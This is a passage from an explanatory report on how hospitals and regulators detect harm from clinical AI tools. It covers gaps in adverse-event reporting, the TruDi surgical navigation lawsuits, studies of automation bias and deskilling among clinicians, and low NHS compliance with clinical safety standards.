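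Harm is easier to detect when a hospital pools its doctors' experience. If 20 radiologists each take the shortcut 500 times, they will harm about 10 patients between them, and somebody will recognise about 2 of those harms. The chance that nobody recognises any of these harms is only about 14%, so somebody in the hospital probably knows of at least one. But around 18 of the 20 radiologists will know of no harm in their own cases, and they can honestly tell a new colleague that they've never had a problem.

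Under the statistical "rule of three", an event that has not occurred in *n* uses could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This is the rate *p* at which *n* uses without an event would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

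By this rule, after 500 uses without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 uses without a recognised harm if staff recognise every harm, and 15,000 if they recognise only a fifth. The 24 shuttle flights that returned safely before the Challenger disaster were compatible with a risk of disaster of up to about 1 in 8 per flight.

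The absence of recognised harm is some evidence that a shortcut is safe. If a shortcut harmed 1 patient in 100 and staff recognised every case, the chance of 500 uses with no recognised harm would be under 1%, so such a record is good evidence against a danger that is both common and obvious. But if staff recognised only a fifth of those harms, the chance of the same record would be 37%.

### What regulators collect

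National reporting systems exist partly because no single doctor or hospital sees enough cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps reports of problems in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but reporting malfunctions is optional. All reporting is optional for individual clinicians and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026). In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system called AEMS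 would replace MAUDE in May, but the published analyses of AI devices use the older database.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs the British equivalent, the Yellow Card scheme. The scheme began in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, so that doctors could report suspected side effects of drugs, and it now also covers medical devices, including software. Clinicians, patients and carers can report an incident even if they only suspect that a device contributed to it. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents to the agency. The main published counts of AI device reports come from American data, so much less is known about the AI reports the Yellow Card scheme has received.

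Both systems depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong with a particular patient, suspecting the device and finding time to write a report. In the clot example, both the tool and the radiologist missed two to seven patients, and nobody may ever notice that something went wrong in those cases.

### Few reports, about few devices

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and a home blood glucose monitor used with a smartphone app. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its table gives 82% for the four most-reported product types. Either way, most of the devices had no reports. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical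 Devices*, found no reports for 655 of the 691 devices they studied. The other 36 had 489 reports, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

Recalls suggest that safety alone can't explain why those 655 devices had no adverse event reports. (In a recall, the manufacturer often corrects the device or updates its software, and the product may stay on the market.) Of the 40 recalled devices in Lin's study, 26 had no adverse event report. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched European safety notices as well as MAUDE and still found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in their sample of 903.

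In both studies, more than half of the devices recalled for a fault had no matching report. The studies cover many of the same devices, so they aren't fully independent. Some manufacturers may have found the fault in their own testing before it affected a patient, as they should. Ren and colleagues also matched reports by manufacturer and device name, so they could have missed some. Even so, a hospital that finds no MAUDE reports for its tool has very little evidence that the tool is free of faults.

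A long list of reports is hard to interpret too. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a rate from the number of reports. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers with the most reports may just be more diligent about reporting. One remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the people meant to get it.

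Few reports about AI devices describe near misses, although near misses should be much more common than harms in everyday work. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. A near miss occurs whenever a radiologist catches a clot that the tool missed, which happens between 11 and 16 times per 1,000 scans in the illustrative example. The reported share is probably low because people don't report many near misses and because reporting rules concentrate on serious events.

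### How AI's part drops out of the record

Even when somebody files a report, it may be useless for working out what the AI did. Every report that Babic and colleagues studied was missing the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with about 22% and 13% for devices in general. Location is one of the first things an investigator would want to know, because an AI tool's accuracy can vary from one hospital to the next.

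Investigators may not be able to find the reports that involve AI. The systems for naming medical devices have no codes specific to AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. The researchers had to screen reports by hand, and the text-analysis software they tried wasn't accurate enough.

MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and these categories can mislead in both directions. Babic and colleagues found two deaths in their sample, both among users of the glucose monitor, and in each case the person who reported the death had indicated that the device wasn't involved. Another patient had a false negative result from HeartFlow, a company that analyses heart scans. The error was discovered only because the patient later developed serious chest pain and had a CT scan. HeartFlow investigated and blamed one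 of its human analysts, not the software, but the event remained in the database as an injury linked to an AI device.

More basically, an AI tool can harm patients without malfunctioning. A sensitivity of 0.88 means that the tool will miss 12% of clots, so the hospital should have expected the 18 misses in the example when it bought the tool. None of them is obviously a fault to report. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about probabilities. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that isn't necessarily an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. But this kind of fault, like drift, appears only when someone puts many results together, and the reporting system handles one event at a time.

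Doctors also don't usually report a tool for being unhelpful. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that works so badly that doctors ignore it. The doctors have no particular reason to tell the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has nothing to pass on to the FDA. The researchers compare this with crime statistics, which count arrests but not offences where nobody was caught.

When an AI tool fails to flag a clot and the radiologist also misses it, the simplest explanation is that the radiologist made an error, which is true. The radiologist signed the report, and the hospital already has a process for handling reading errors. It is much harder to establish whether the lack of a flag made the radiologist search less carefully, and after a few weeks even the radiologist may not remember. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory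 Databases*, list the failure to connect an event with a device as one reason device problems go unreported.

Software updates make the connection even harder to trace. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had changed software version. Unless the hospital stored the tool's output and version number at the time, an investigator who runs the scan through the tool again may be testing a different version.

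*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, modelled on the meetings at which doctors discuss complications and deaths. Hospitals would review near misses as well as harms, including events in which AI's contribution is "uncertain but plausible". Reviewers would try to reconstruct what happened, classify the failure and track whether anyone fixed it. Including plausible cases is sensible, because a hospital that waits for proof of AI's role will rarely investigate anything. But staff would also have to spend time on cases where AI turns out to have been irrelevant.

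Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* that failed AI projects often go unpublished, so other hospitals repeat them. They also found that vendors don't always carry out post-market surveillance.

### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

The TruDi Navigation System shows how difficult it can be to identify a cause from many reports. The system displays the position of the surgeon's instruments inside the patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system, which had already been on the market for about three years.

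Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compared reports made to the FDA before and after that change. The agency had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before it, and received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. According to these reports, which the FDA does not describe as confirmed, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where TruDi had allegedly given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull.

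The large increase in reports doesn't show that AI caused the injuries. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations in each period, and if many more surgeons were using TruDi after 2021, reports would have gone up anyway. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident. It's unclear, too, which part of the system any fault was in. Acclarent described the AI feature as software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors were in the displayed position of an instrument, which may or may not depend on that software.

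Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations have sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on both, Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Both allege that TruDi's AI contributed to the injury of a carotid artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain. Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI as "a marketing tool", that the surgeon warned the company about unresolved problems, and that the company set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't verify the allegations or establish whether the surgeon warned the company. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent. His lawyer said he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

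Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says in court filings that it only distributed TruDi and didn't design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any of the alleged injuries. Both cases were still open when Reuters published its article.

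An appeal ruling from before Ralph sued shows how little a patient may be able to find out. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) recounts that Ralph had asked to question an Acclarent representative under oath to learn whether her injury was the fault of the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or the device and its AI. She already had a sworn statement from the surgeon and testimony from the monitoring company, but her lawyer told the court that these hadn't settled the question. The surgeon's records showed he had "no idea" he was near the artery, and the monitoring company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working. The lawyer also wanted to know whether Acclarent's own engineers or another company had redesigned the software.

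The trial court granted Ralph's request, but the appeals court overturned that decision in June 2024, two years after her operation. It held that she hadn't shown why the benefit of questioning the company before suing outweighed the burden. Acclarent had offered to identify the AI supplier in a sworn statement. The court made no finding about whether the AI was defective.

TruDi's display has had one documented fault. In September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using a particular curette, a scraping instrument, with one version of the software because the screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and lists leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences. But the recall concerned a curette, and Ralph and Fernihough had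 balloon procedures. The recall record also doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear whether the design change was related to the machine learning that Acclarent had added.

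## How checking changes as clinicians get used to a tool

Clinicians who seldom see a tool's errors have little reason to keep looking for them, so they would naturally check its output less over time. A large study of a real hospital system found such a change, but its data are consistent with the radiologists either becoming too trusting or learning that the tool was usually right.

### Five years with a clot detector

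Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 chest scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at a large US academic health system between 2012 and 2024. In total, 389 radiologists signed the reports. Eight sites introduced the same FDA-cleared AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022, but the three largest, which had three-quarters of the scans, started within two weeks of each other.

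This tool marks flagged scans with an orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious area, and unflagged scans with a grey mark.

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the tool's flags by signing a report that said there was no clot. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the tool found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time, and this hardly changed.

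The 97% agreement mostly reflects how uncommon clots are, rather than deference to the tool. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 10% of scans, so someone who reported clots at random at that rate, without looking at the images or the AI result, would still agree with about 90% of the tool's negative results.

The average number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from order to diagnosis stayed at a little over three and a half hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the tool made the work more efficient, though they accept that staffing changes could also explain the higher volume. Clot scans are only part of radiologists' work, so their total workload may not have doubled. The time from order to diagnosis also includes waiting for the scanner, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone looked at the images.

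Mortality at one year was almost the same before the tool arrived (11.7%) and afterwards (11.8%), but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, which is more than chance would easily explain. The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, which is true only of the one-year figure. Both comparisons use unadjusted figures. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic, so the later patients may have been sicker.

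Mortality is too insensitive to show whether checking got worse. More than 30% of patients with an untreated pulmonary embolism die. If radiologists missed one more clot per 1,000 patients, mortality would rise by about 0.03 percentage points, well below the 30-day comparison's standard error of 0.15 points.

The researchers had AI results for only 86% of the scans done after the tool went live. They may have failed to match some results to scans, but some scans may also never have reached the tool, for example because a routing rule stopped matching them.

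### Radiologists who ignore flags and radiologists who study them

Some radiologists rejected half of the tool's flags and others accepted nearly all of them. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. For the most sceptical radiologists, at the 95th percentile, the rate fell from 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that some doctors may have deferred too much to the tool at first and later relied more on their own judgement.

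Part of this variation is probably due to chance. A radiologist with the median workload read about five of these scans a month, so the tool would flag about seven of them a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting each flag, about 41% of those with seven flags would reject none, and about 20% would reject at least two, a rate of 29% or more.

The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over the key image behind a flag before signing the report. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of flags agreed with the tool 81% of the time. Agreement was 91% among those who hovered over about 26% of flags, and 81% again among those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the least engaged group was bypassing the alerts, while the most engaged group was examining them closely and finding reasons to disagree. Hovering is a crude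 measure of attention, but if they're right, a department that counted only disagreements couldn't tell its most careful users from those who ignored the tool.

Radiologists' personal characteristics explained little about how often they rejected flags. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Neither experience nor time of day made a clear difference. Radiologists rejected 15% of flags at night and 18% during the day, which is weak support for the idea that tired doctors defer more.

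### Learning or automation bias

When a hospital introduces a tool, its radiologists don't know how good it is. They may reject many correct flags, learn later that the patients did have clots, and reasonably become more willing to accept the next flag. The fall from 30% to 12% could reflect this learning, or it could reflect automation bias, with radiologists gradually giving up their own judgement. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both explanations open and add that a hospital's incentives may encourage agreement, since a radiologist who rejects a correct flag could face a claim for a missed diagnosis.

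More mundane explanations are also possible. The vendor improved the tool's interface during the study, and the group of radiologists changed. Radiologists were active for an average of only 1.7 years of the period with AI, so some of the later readers were probably newcomers whose own rejection rate had never been 30%.

An invented example shows why the rejection rate can't settle the matter. Of 100 flags, 85 mark real clots and 15 are false.

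| | Real clots rejected (of 85) | False flags rejected (of 15) | All flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Year two, if radiologists have learned | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Year two, if they just defer more | 7 | 5 | 12 |

In both versions of year two, radiologists reject 12% of flags. If they have learned, they accept four false flags and reject one real clot. If they just defer more, they accept ten false flags and still reject seven real clots. Each false flag they accept may put a patient on blood thinners unnecessarily.

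Three kinds of data would help to separate these explanations:

- **Independent truth labels.** Experts who have seen neither the AI result nor the original report would read a random sample of scans, including unflagged ones. The hospital could then fill in a table like the one above with real numbers.
- **Planted errors.** Radiologists would occasionally get a test scan with a deliberately wrong AI result. If they caught fewer of these errors each year, that would point to automation bias. The hospital would have to use old scans, or make sure that no planted error could affect a patient's care.
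- **Readings made before the AI result appears.** Radiologists would record a provisional answer, then see the tool's result and decide whether to change their minds. This shows whether the tool corrects their mistakes or talks them out of correct answers.

The hospital system may already have something close to the last of these. For the typical radiologist, nearly all alerts arrived after the scan was open. Researchers could compare reports drafted before the alert with those drafted after it, although a draft doesn't always reflect a radiologist's considered opinion.

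Follow-up scans are a weaker substitute for truth labels. Of 35,896 patients with an AI-assisted first scan, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected the tool's flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the tool both found a clot on the second in 31% of cases. Judging by the published percentages, however, this group contained only about 26 patients, and some of those clots may have formed between the scans.

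When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool missed, neither found one on 54% of the second scans. The first diagnosis could still have been right, because blood thinners give the body time to dissolve a clot. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of cases.

### Checking letters drafted by a chatbot

The clot study measured agreement, which is only indirectly related to checking. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, about checking itself. They invited 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists to take part in early 2026 and analysed 126 responses. Of the respondents, 56 used generative AI at least once a week to help write clinical documents. Most of these 56 used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge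 summaries.

On average, these regular users estimated that they checked 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in the patient's record. Yet 36 of the 56 (64%) had come across at least one clinically relevant error, such as a wrong dose, an invented finding or a missing diagnosis. Nearly three-quarters said they were concerned about factual errors, about the same proportion as among the other respondents.

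Users who trusted the AI's accuracy more tended to check less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Users who had seen a clinically relevant error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who hadn't.

One explanation is that a bad experience makes people more careful. Another is that people who check more find more errors. More worryingly, a doctor who checks less will find fewer errors, trust the tool more as a result, and then check even less. The survey can't confirm this because it recorded everyone's attitudes and habits only once.

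The survey has other considerable limits. All the respondents worked at one centre, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The 70% is the users' own estimate, and few clinicians would want to admit to signing letters they hadn't read. Users may also have sensibly checked some documents more closely than others, for example by skimming a translated appointment letter but reading every line of a medication list. Stoiacovici and colleagues didn't ask which documents went unchecked, or compare any of them with the patients' records.

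### Experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters can plant errors because no patient depends on the result. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

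These differences are large, but in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying them to ordinary practice. The AI was simulated, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists knew that no patient would be harmed. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can badly mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work.

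For hospitals, the more important question is how clinicians perform when a tool misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten NHS breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test set of 60 mammograms included 14 in which the AI had missed something and 14 with false alarms. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. They also looked at these cases for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A 39% catch rate would be well below even the pessimistic 60% in the earlier example of clots missed by both tool and radiologist, but this test was small and had far more AI errors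 than usual.

A tool can also help by narrowing attention. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes another eye-tracking study in which AI helped radiologists detect breast cancer more accurately and focus more on suspicious areas. A radiologist who follows the AI's prompts does better when the prompts are in the right places, but worse when one is missing.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, trainee radiologists chose the right management in 84% of cases when the AI advice was correct and 67% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell mainly among those early in their training. But the NHS readers were highly experienced, and they were still affected when the AI flagged nothing.

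Training doctors in AI may not be enough to protect them from wrong advice. Sánchez's review describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The review also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much damage whether doctors believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

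### Experiments in which clinicians resist the tool

Other experiments have found that clinicians give AI too little weight, which researchers call automation neglect. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on how people respond to AI advice, summarises the study as finding that the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than its accuracy deserved and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same information. A shadow on the image can mislead both the radiologist and the tool, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

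Clinicians can be more likely to correct errors made by software than errors made by colleagues. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, asked four radiologists to act as second readers for mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was sometimes a radiologist and sometimes an AI tool. One of the researchers was employed by the tool's manufacturer. The odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the AI had made it as when a radiologist had. Second readers corrected 19% of errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading, and 14% when they didn't.

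This extra scrutiny mostly removed the AI's false alarms, which a radiologist can see and dismiss. It didn't fully make up for how many there were, since final accuracy was 81% when the AI read first and 85% when a human did. The second readers had seen a summary of the tool's common mistakes before they started.

Scepticism can also lead clinicians to reject a tool's correct advice. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 NHS readers settled disagreements in a study of 50,000 women's mammograms. They rightly overruled many of the AI's recommendations to recall healthy women, but they also overruled some to recall women whose cancers were found later.

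Automation bias and automation neglect can occur in the same person. A radiologist who can't tell the tool's good advice from its bad advice will give both some weight, which may be too little when the tool is right and too much when it's wrong. Even an ideal reader would accept some of a very accurate tool's mistakes. So if people are less accurate on cases chosen because the tool fails on them, that doesn't by itself show that they rely on the tool too much.

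*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes an experiment that recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, the AI would improve accuracy overall if it were right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the break-even point would be about 42%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, though a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary second look.

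### Skill without the tool

A clinician who is supposed to catch a tool's errors must still be able to do the job without it. The most widely discussed evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

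Sánchez considers this an early signal. Nobody randomised the procedures, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend over the six months could explain the drop. Even if the tool did cause it, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they'd got used to having help, rather than lost any skill.

In a Norwegian trial, by contrast, neither experienced nor less experienced doctors did significantly worse at finding polyps after an AI tool was taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before using the tool, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors, the figures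 were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

Timing could explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That would offer little reassurance to a hospital where the tool is always on, because a radiologist whose tool goes down for an afternoon is more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones.

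The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest loss either. For experienced doctors, the data were compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study from Kraków, compared six doctors and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. It is too early to assume that AI generally erodes skill, and there is almost no direct evidence on whether it does so in radiology.

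### When less checking is justified

Doctors don't repeat every blood test, and this isn't considered deviance. They can rely on the results partly because laboratories regularly run control samples with known values. Checking an AI tool less can likewise be reasonable if somebody has measured its performance and found it reliable enough.

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI randomised trial of about 106,000 women, AI helped decide which mammograms needed two readers, and about 90% went to one. According to Sánchez, this cut the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the lighter checking didn't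 increase them. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

The Swedish radiologists read less because the trial had openly changed the procedure and counted what the new procedure missed. A radiologist elsewhere who starts skimming unflagged scans because the tool seems reliable may be right to trust it, but has no such count. If the department's standard still requires a full reading, skimming departs from that standard, and it becomes normalised deviance once colleagues take it for granted.

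A good result at one hospital also doesn't guarantee a good result at another. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography tool did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the NHS. When it was run at 12 working sites, without affecting care, the new images differed enough that the researchers had to reset its threshold.

It also matters which check clinicians are giving up. A hospital might find good evidence for accepting the clot tool's flags more readily but none for skimming the scans it doesn't flag. In the US clot study, radiologists' overall rate of finding clots the tool had missed stayed at 2–3%, which is mildly reassuring. But the median radiologist's rate fell, and without independent labels nobody can tell whether there were fewer such clots to find or radiologists were looking less carefully.

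A low rate of disagreement can't replace that evidence, since it can result from either an accurate tool or an inattentive radiologist. The Romanian clinicians had even less evidence to rely on. They didn't check about 30% of the AI's drafts line by line, and only one in five respondents knew of any hospital guidance on generative AI. Some of those drafts may have been safe to skim, but identifying them would require auditing finished letters against patients' records.

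## When required safety assessments are routinely missing

An organisation can get used to skipping a safety check, just as a doctor or nurse can. A hospital may start using software without a required assessment, and after enough years without obvious problems, its managers may stop thinking of the assessment as missing. The clearest data on missing assessments come from England, where two national standards require written safety documents and researchers could ask each NHS organisation whether it had them.

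### Two standards and two documents

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software. The manufacturer's clinical safety officer has to identify how the product could harm patients, assess each risk and record what the company has done about it. This evidence is called a clinical safety case. DCB0160 requires a similar assessment from each organisation that deploys the product.

For the clot-detection tool, the vendor would list hazards such as a missed small clot. The hospital would then consider its own setup, and might ask what happens if somebody renames a scanner protocol and scans stop reaching the tool, or if a radiologist on a night shift takes the lack of a flag as a clear result. The vendor can't answer those questions because it doesn't know the hospital's routing rules or staffing. So one DCB0129 safety case can serve every customer, but each hospital needs its own DCB0160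 assessment and has to review it when the software changes.

It's less clear how binding the standards are. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) describes both as legal requirements. But NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says organisations must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than having to comply. Parliament has since changed the underlying law. The general duty became "must comply" in July 2025, and since February 2026 the law has allowed a similar duty for IT suppliers. But the current standards still carry the weaker duty, and NHS England will probably use the new powers only when it revises them.

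### What NHS organisations could produce

Nobody keeps a central record of who complies, so in February and March 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Most were trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and the rest were integrated care boards, which plan local care. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of them reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital systems, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

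| Safety documents on record | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The totals differ because some organisations answered only some of the questions. The paper's headline figure of more than 10,000 systems without documents is extrapolated from the 5,982 in the last row.

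The median organisation had both documents for 25.6% of its systems. This is higher than the overall 17.3% because organisations with many systems tended to have both documents for a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations had both documents for every system they used, while sixteen had both for none. The largest of the thirteen had 50 systems, so full compliance is possible beyond very small organisations.

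These figures cover all digital health technologies, including patient records and prescribing software. The researchers didn't count AI tools separately, so the figures for AI could be better or worse than the average.

A hospital without a safety case may still have tested its system thoroughly, or the manufacturer may have a safety case that the hospital never asked for. Having the document doesn't prove that anyone took care, either. Oskrochi and colleagues mention safety cases that were barely edited templates or copies of another organisation's, and they didn't assess the quality of the ones in their study.

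Even the number of systems is uncertain. One trust reported 1,115, while three others reported only three each. Another respondent thought the standards covered only its five core patient-record systems.

### The reasons organisations gave

A few of the comments that organisations added to their replies show how a missing assessment can become policy. One organisation reviews its older systems only after a serious incident or when they are due for further development. Another began its clinical safety work in 2022 and chose to cover only new systems and upgrades. These were deliberate decisions, closer to NASA signing waivers than to a nurse scanning a spare barcode.

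A third organisation doesn't ask for the manufacturer's safety case when it buys software, because suppliers should provide one by default, but it doesn't record whether they do. This is close to diffusion of responsibility between buyer and supplier.

In October 2024 the clinical safety officers' council of Digital Health Networks gave some support to leaving old systems alone, arguing that the risk is probably lower in systems that have run for many years without trouble. That may be true on average, since a common and obvious fault would have shown up by now.

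But Oskrochi and colleagues give examples of faults that lasted for years. One supplier's software miscalculated QRISK2, a score for the risk of heart attack and stroke, from 2009 to 2016, affecting at least 260,000 people. Problems with the national breast screening system affected 122,000 women over nine years. These examples show that a policy of waiting for an incident can leave a serious fault in place for a long time. Because they are notorious failures, we can't use them to estimate how many old systems have hidden faults.

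The council's chair, Ben Jeeves, called the study's findings "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. If people who work in digital safety already expected most of the documents to be missing, that is some evidence of normalisation. But the survey covers only one period, so it can't show how the habit developed.

### About one safety officer each

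The same research team looked for causes in a follow-up paper, *Unfit for the future?*, published in BMJ Innovations in August 2026. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, organisations had an average of about one full-time-equivalent clinical safety officer, with 1.3 in trusts and 0.4 in integrated care boards. These figures are probably too high, because comments suggested that most officers fitted the work around another job. Twenty-two organisations couldn't say how much time their officers spent on it. Eleven had made it part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse, which gives the officer influence but little time for the work.

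If a full-time officer works about 220 days a year, 1.3 officers provide about 286 days. The average trust reported 107 systems, which leaves fewer than three days a year for all work on each one, including new assessments, software updates and incidents.

The follow-up identifies four causes of non-compliance, each of which makes the others worse:

- staff don't understand the standards well
- systems of governance and oversight are immature
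- the processes for assessing products are ineffective
- organisations treat the safety officer's work as an addition to somebody's existing job

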